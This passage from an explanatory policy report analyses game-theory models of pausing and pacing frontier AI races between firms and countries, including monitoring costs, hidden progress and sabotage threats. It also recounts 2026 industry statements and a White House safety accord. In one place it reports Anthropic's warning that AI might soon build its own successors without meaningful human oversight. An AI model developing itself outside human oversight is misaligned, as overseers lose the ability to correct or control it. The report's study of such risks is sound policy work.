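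Pacing lets the follower catch up, so the leader loses its lead. A company might accept that if it kept earning money, but a government that feared a rival could win permanently might not. The model also has only two firms, and both know the true risk. In the example above, a follower that estimated the risk at 0.3% a month would have no reason to pace, even if the leader estimated it at 2%.

### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

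Fudenberg and Koh model secret leads by assuming that firms see each other's capabilities only when they release a model, after a fixed delay. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, a six-month delay lets a firm that cheats build a lead worth three months of full-speed progress. Its rival can race once it finds out, but it can't catch up because neither firm can exceed the top speed.

The length of the delay makes no difference when the risk is low, because pacing fails anyway, or when the risk is high enough for pacing to work despite any delay. At risk levels in between, pacing works only if the delay is short enough. In the numerical example, which discounts future profits at 2% a month, pacing can last at a monthly risk of 0.6% only if the delay is under about seven months. At a monthly risk of 1%, the limit is about 40 months.

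A firm may therefore benefit from committing to reveal its progress before release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could work inside companies and track their research. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams could become less careful when they knew each other's capabilities, but the teams in their model chose a safety level only once. When rivals can keep responding to each other, seeing each other's progress also lets them detect and punish cheating.

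### How long a leader can pause before a follower arrives

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes.

Suppose the follower is 30 points behind and gains five points a month, one from its own research and four from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower will take about 12 months to catch up, rather than the six it would take at its current speed, because it learns less from the leader as the gap narrows. When it is 15 points behind, for example, it gains only three points a month, two of them from the leader.

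The formula for the time to catch up is

ln(1 + u) / δ,

where u is the ratio of borrowed progress to the follower's own progress when the leader stops, and δ is the share of the gap that borrowing closes each month. In the example, u is 4 and δ is 4/30, which gives 12.1 months. A follower that made all its progress through its own research would need only six.

Gan assumes a six-month gap and a 12-month catch-up time, both taken from the AI Futures Project, and calculates from them that the follower would have to get 81% of its progress from the leader.

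A leader can also slow down instead of stopping. If the leader advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research (one point a month in the example), the follower never overtakes it. But the gap still shrinks, so the leader has less time for a full pause later.

### How secret progress limits a joint pause

Gan argues that an agreement to pause research becomes harder to keep over time, even though the gap between the two countries stays the same while both have stopped. Both continue to add computing power, which doubles every six months in the model, so a country that secretly restarts its research late in the pause can advance faster than one that cheats at the beginning.

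In Gan's example, keeping the pause is worth 2.5 to each country, before the cost of monitoring, and getting away with cheating is worth 3.2. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and they race, which is worth 1. A 32% chance of being caught is enough to make cheating no better than complying, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

For the leader, "in time" means before the follower draws level. As that period gets shorter, the countries have to spend more on monitoring to keep the chance of detection at 32%:

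| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to draw level | Value of the pause to each country after monitoring costs (a race is worth 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The agreement can last 18.9 months, after which monitoring costs more than the countries gain by avoiding a race. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, but if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. If the leader needed a month to respond by restarting its research, the limit would fall to 14.8 months.

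The countries could also extend the agreement by promising to do equal amounts of safety research, which would make cooperation more valuable to both. In one version, this raises the limit from 18.9 to 25.5 months. That is still much shorter than the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which inspectors would count chips and countries would train models only in audited data centres.

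A stronger follower makes an agreement harder to sustain. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement couldn't start at the original cost of monitoring. Two equal developers could start an agreement only if one that cheated would need at least seven months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead.

Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic than Gan that evenly matched developers can agree to slow down. In their model a small lead only raises a firm's profits, while in Gan's model getting ahead can bring strategic control. Such an agreement is therefore much more plausible if neither developer expects a brief lead to decide the race.

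Gan's estimates in months shouldn't be read as forecasts, because the values each country places on the outcomes are invented. The argument also has a gap. In the main scenario, a follower that cheats overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, so cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for military purposes.

### Slowing down without the follower

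The leading companies might agree among themselves to slow down while a foreign follower continues. Gan's results suggest that this could help a lot or make matters worse, depending on the rule they agree on. The results also depend on what happens when one country reaches the final stage, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. That country might be able to end the danger from the other's AI, or the other might continue to the same stage.

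| Policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance if both countries run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader limits the monthly risk from its own AI | 97% | 99% |
| The leader spends 5% of its computing power on capabilities and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

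A limit on monthly risk makes the leader's own AI safer, but it slows the leader most at high levels of capability, where the risk is greatest. The follower then draws close while both countries have dangerous systems. A steady limit on capability research partly avoids this problem by spreading the delay over the whole period.

The second column is worse because the follower's AI remains dangerous after the leader has finished. In that case, even a two-year joint pause removes only a fifth of the risk, partly because the follower's safety research is less effective. Without the follower's cooperation, a leader can reduce the danger from its own systems but may have little effect on the total risk.

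### From Anthropic's June report to the White House accord

During 2026, the leading developers became much more willing to say that they should slow down, but they didn't agree on a slower pace.

On June 4, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

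On July 28, employees of several companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

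The signatories wanted the option of slowing down later, and didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. They signed as individuals, so the statement didn't bind their employers. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a smaller American developer, wrote that he would like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

Amodei went further in September, when he wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its models. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei proposed three steps, which developers and governments needn't take strictly in order:

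1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects some forms of coordination to face legal obstacles and need government support.
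3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step addresses hidden progress, since evaluators inside a company could tell its rivals whether it was keeping a promise to slow down, even before it released anything. The second step sets the speed limit. Altman and Musk had backed Amodei's call by September 12, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026).

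The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. President Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy the most capable models:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems.
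- A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal duties, and none of its reported terms limits how fast a company may develop AI. On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, as Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

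The accord might still help the companies agree on a pace later, because outside auditors could learn to check claims about unreleased models. But the auditors report to the board of the company they audit, so a rival might not find out that the company had sped up. Controls that make development safer could also encourage some companies to go faster, as extra safety research does in Gan's earlier model of competing labs.

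Trump ruled out the third of Amodei's steps, cooperation with China on AI safety, at least for now. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on October 2 that he had rejected it despite progress at a summit with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

### The December statement on cryptography

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses their researchers had found in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models, and had reported them to the US government. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

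The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. But they didn't announce a slowdown, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research wouldn't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

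This is better evidence of cooperation between close rivals than their general support for pacing, because both companies withheld something. One company's secrecy would have achieved less if the other had published. But they held back only a particular kind of dangerous knowledge, not the development of the models that produced it. They also warned that "American labs are not the only research labs", and responded by moving their own systems to safer cryptography by mid-2027. They evidently expect other developers to find the same weaknesses eventually.

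### The missing followers

Most developers outside the leading American group took little part in these efforts. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* names Mistral and Microsoft among the companies whose employees signed the July statement, but it names no Chinese developer.

| Developer | Employees named as signing in July | White House accord | December statement |
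|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft, Mistral | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | No | No | No |

The absence of open-weight developers matters little for the accord as it stands, because a company that adds auditors without slowing down gives its followers little chance to catch up. That may be why six competitors agreed to it so easily. Their absence would matter more under a speed limit, because open-weight developers are close enough behind to catch up during a long pause, even with less new American work to learn from.

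### Sharing discoveries with the follower

A leader could persuade a follower to stop racing by offering it something it wants. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, proposes that the leader share some of its discoveries if the follower gives up the most dangerous kind of research. It compares this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and get help with civilian nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides much of the technical help.

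Paying the follower to slow down may not work, even though it seems simpler than sharing knowledge. If the leader pays once, the follower can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays every year, it will want to stop paying once it is so far ahead that the follower can no longer compete. A follower that foresees this won't accept the deal. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the follower stays close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise, so both have a reason to comply.

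The countries also avoid making the same discovery twice. The leader can share technology it has already tested, so the follower doesn't have to repeat the leader's mistakes.

Whether a leader and a follower can agree to slow down depends on the size of the gap between them. If early advances in AI bring only small benefits, a follower that is far enough behind can be persuaded to stay out of the race. If early advances and final victory are both very valuable, the leader will make a deal only with a follower close enough to threaten it. In some cases, the gap must be neither too small nor too large. If the gap is in the right range, a deal can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

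The main objection is that the shared knowledge could help the follower build the dangerous technology too. Some critics of the nuclear treaty think civilian assistance has encouraged the spread of weapons technology. Stafford and Trager consider the treaty a success because only nine of about 40 countries capable of building nuclear weapons have done so. They accept that military alliances also helped.

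The problem may be worse for AI, because a method that makes a model better at medical research may also make it better at designing its successor. Sharing could also give the leader less time to respond to cheating. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15, and more sharing would shorten it. American developers are moving away from this kind of bargain; Amodei, for instance, has called for a crackdown on distillation.

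Sharing safety research is more promising. Gan considers a leader that pauses for a year while the follower races, with both countries' AI remaining dangerous until each has finished. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 94%, falling to 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. But safety methods alone may not be enough to stop the follower from racing, and in some of Stafford and colleagues' examples they make cautious rivals bolder.

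### Threatening sabotage

A follower could also try to restrain the leader by threatening to damage its data centres. The leader has less reason to race if it expects to lose its computing power before it can win. Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, and by the AI Futures Project, in which threats of sabotage or destruction help sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

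Suppose racing ahead would be worth 30 more to the leader than slowing down, and a successful attack by the follower would reduce the leader's payoff by 80. If the leader thinks such an attack has a 50% chance of happening, its expected loss is 40, so it slows down. If better defences reduce the chance to 30%, the expected loss is only 24, and the leader races again.

The main objection to relying on sabotage is that the threat may weaken as the leader's technology improves, and more capable AI could help protect the data centres. Gan cites Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also warn that technological advances can make deterrence temporary. The follower might then attack early, while it still could.

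The leader must also believe that the follower would carry out the threat. An attack on another country's data centres could start a war, which the follower might fear more than losing the race. Even the milder threat to resume racing isn't always credible. Using the scenario's 80% risk of catastrophe from a race, Gan finds that a leader that discovers cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than resume racing. Its threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research.

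A country whose AI developers are far behind could still gain influence through sabotage, which depends on its ability to attack data centres rather than on the quality of its models. Sharing research works best when the follower is close enough to the leader to be worth persuading. Companies could trade research if the law allowed it, but a threat to attack data centres would have to come from a government.
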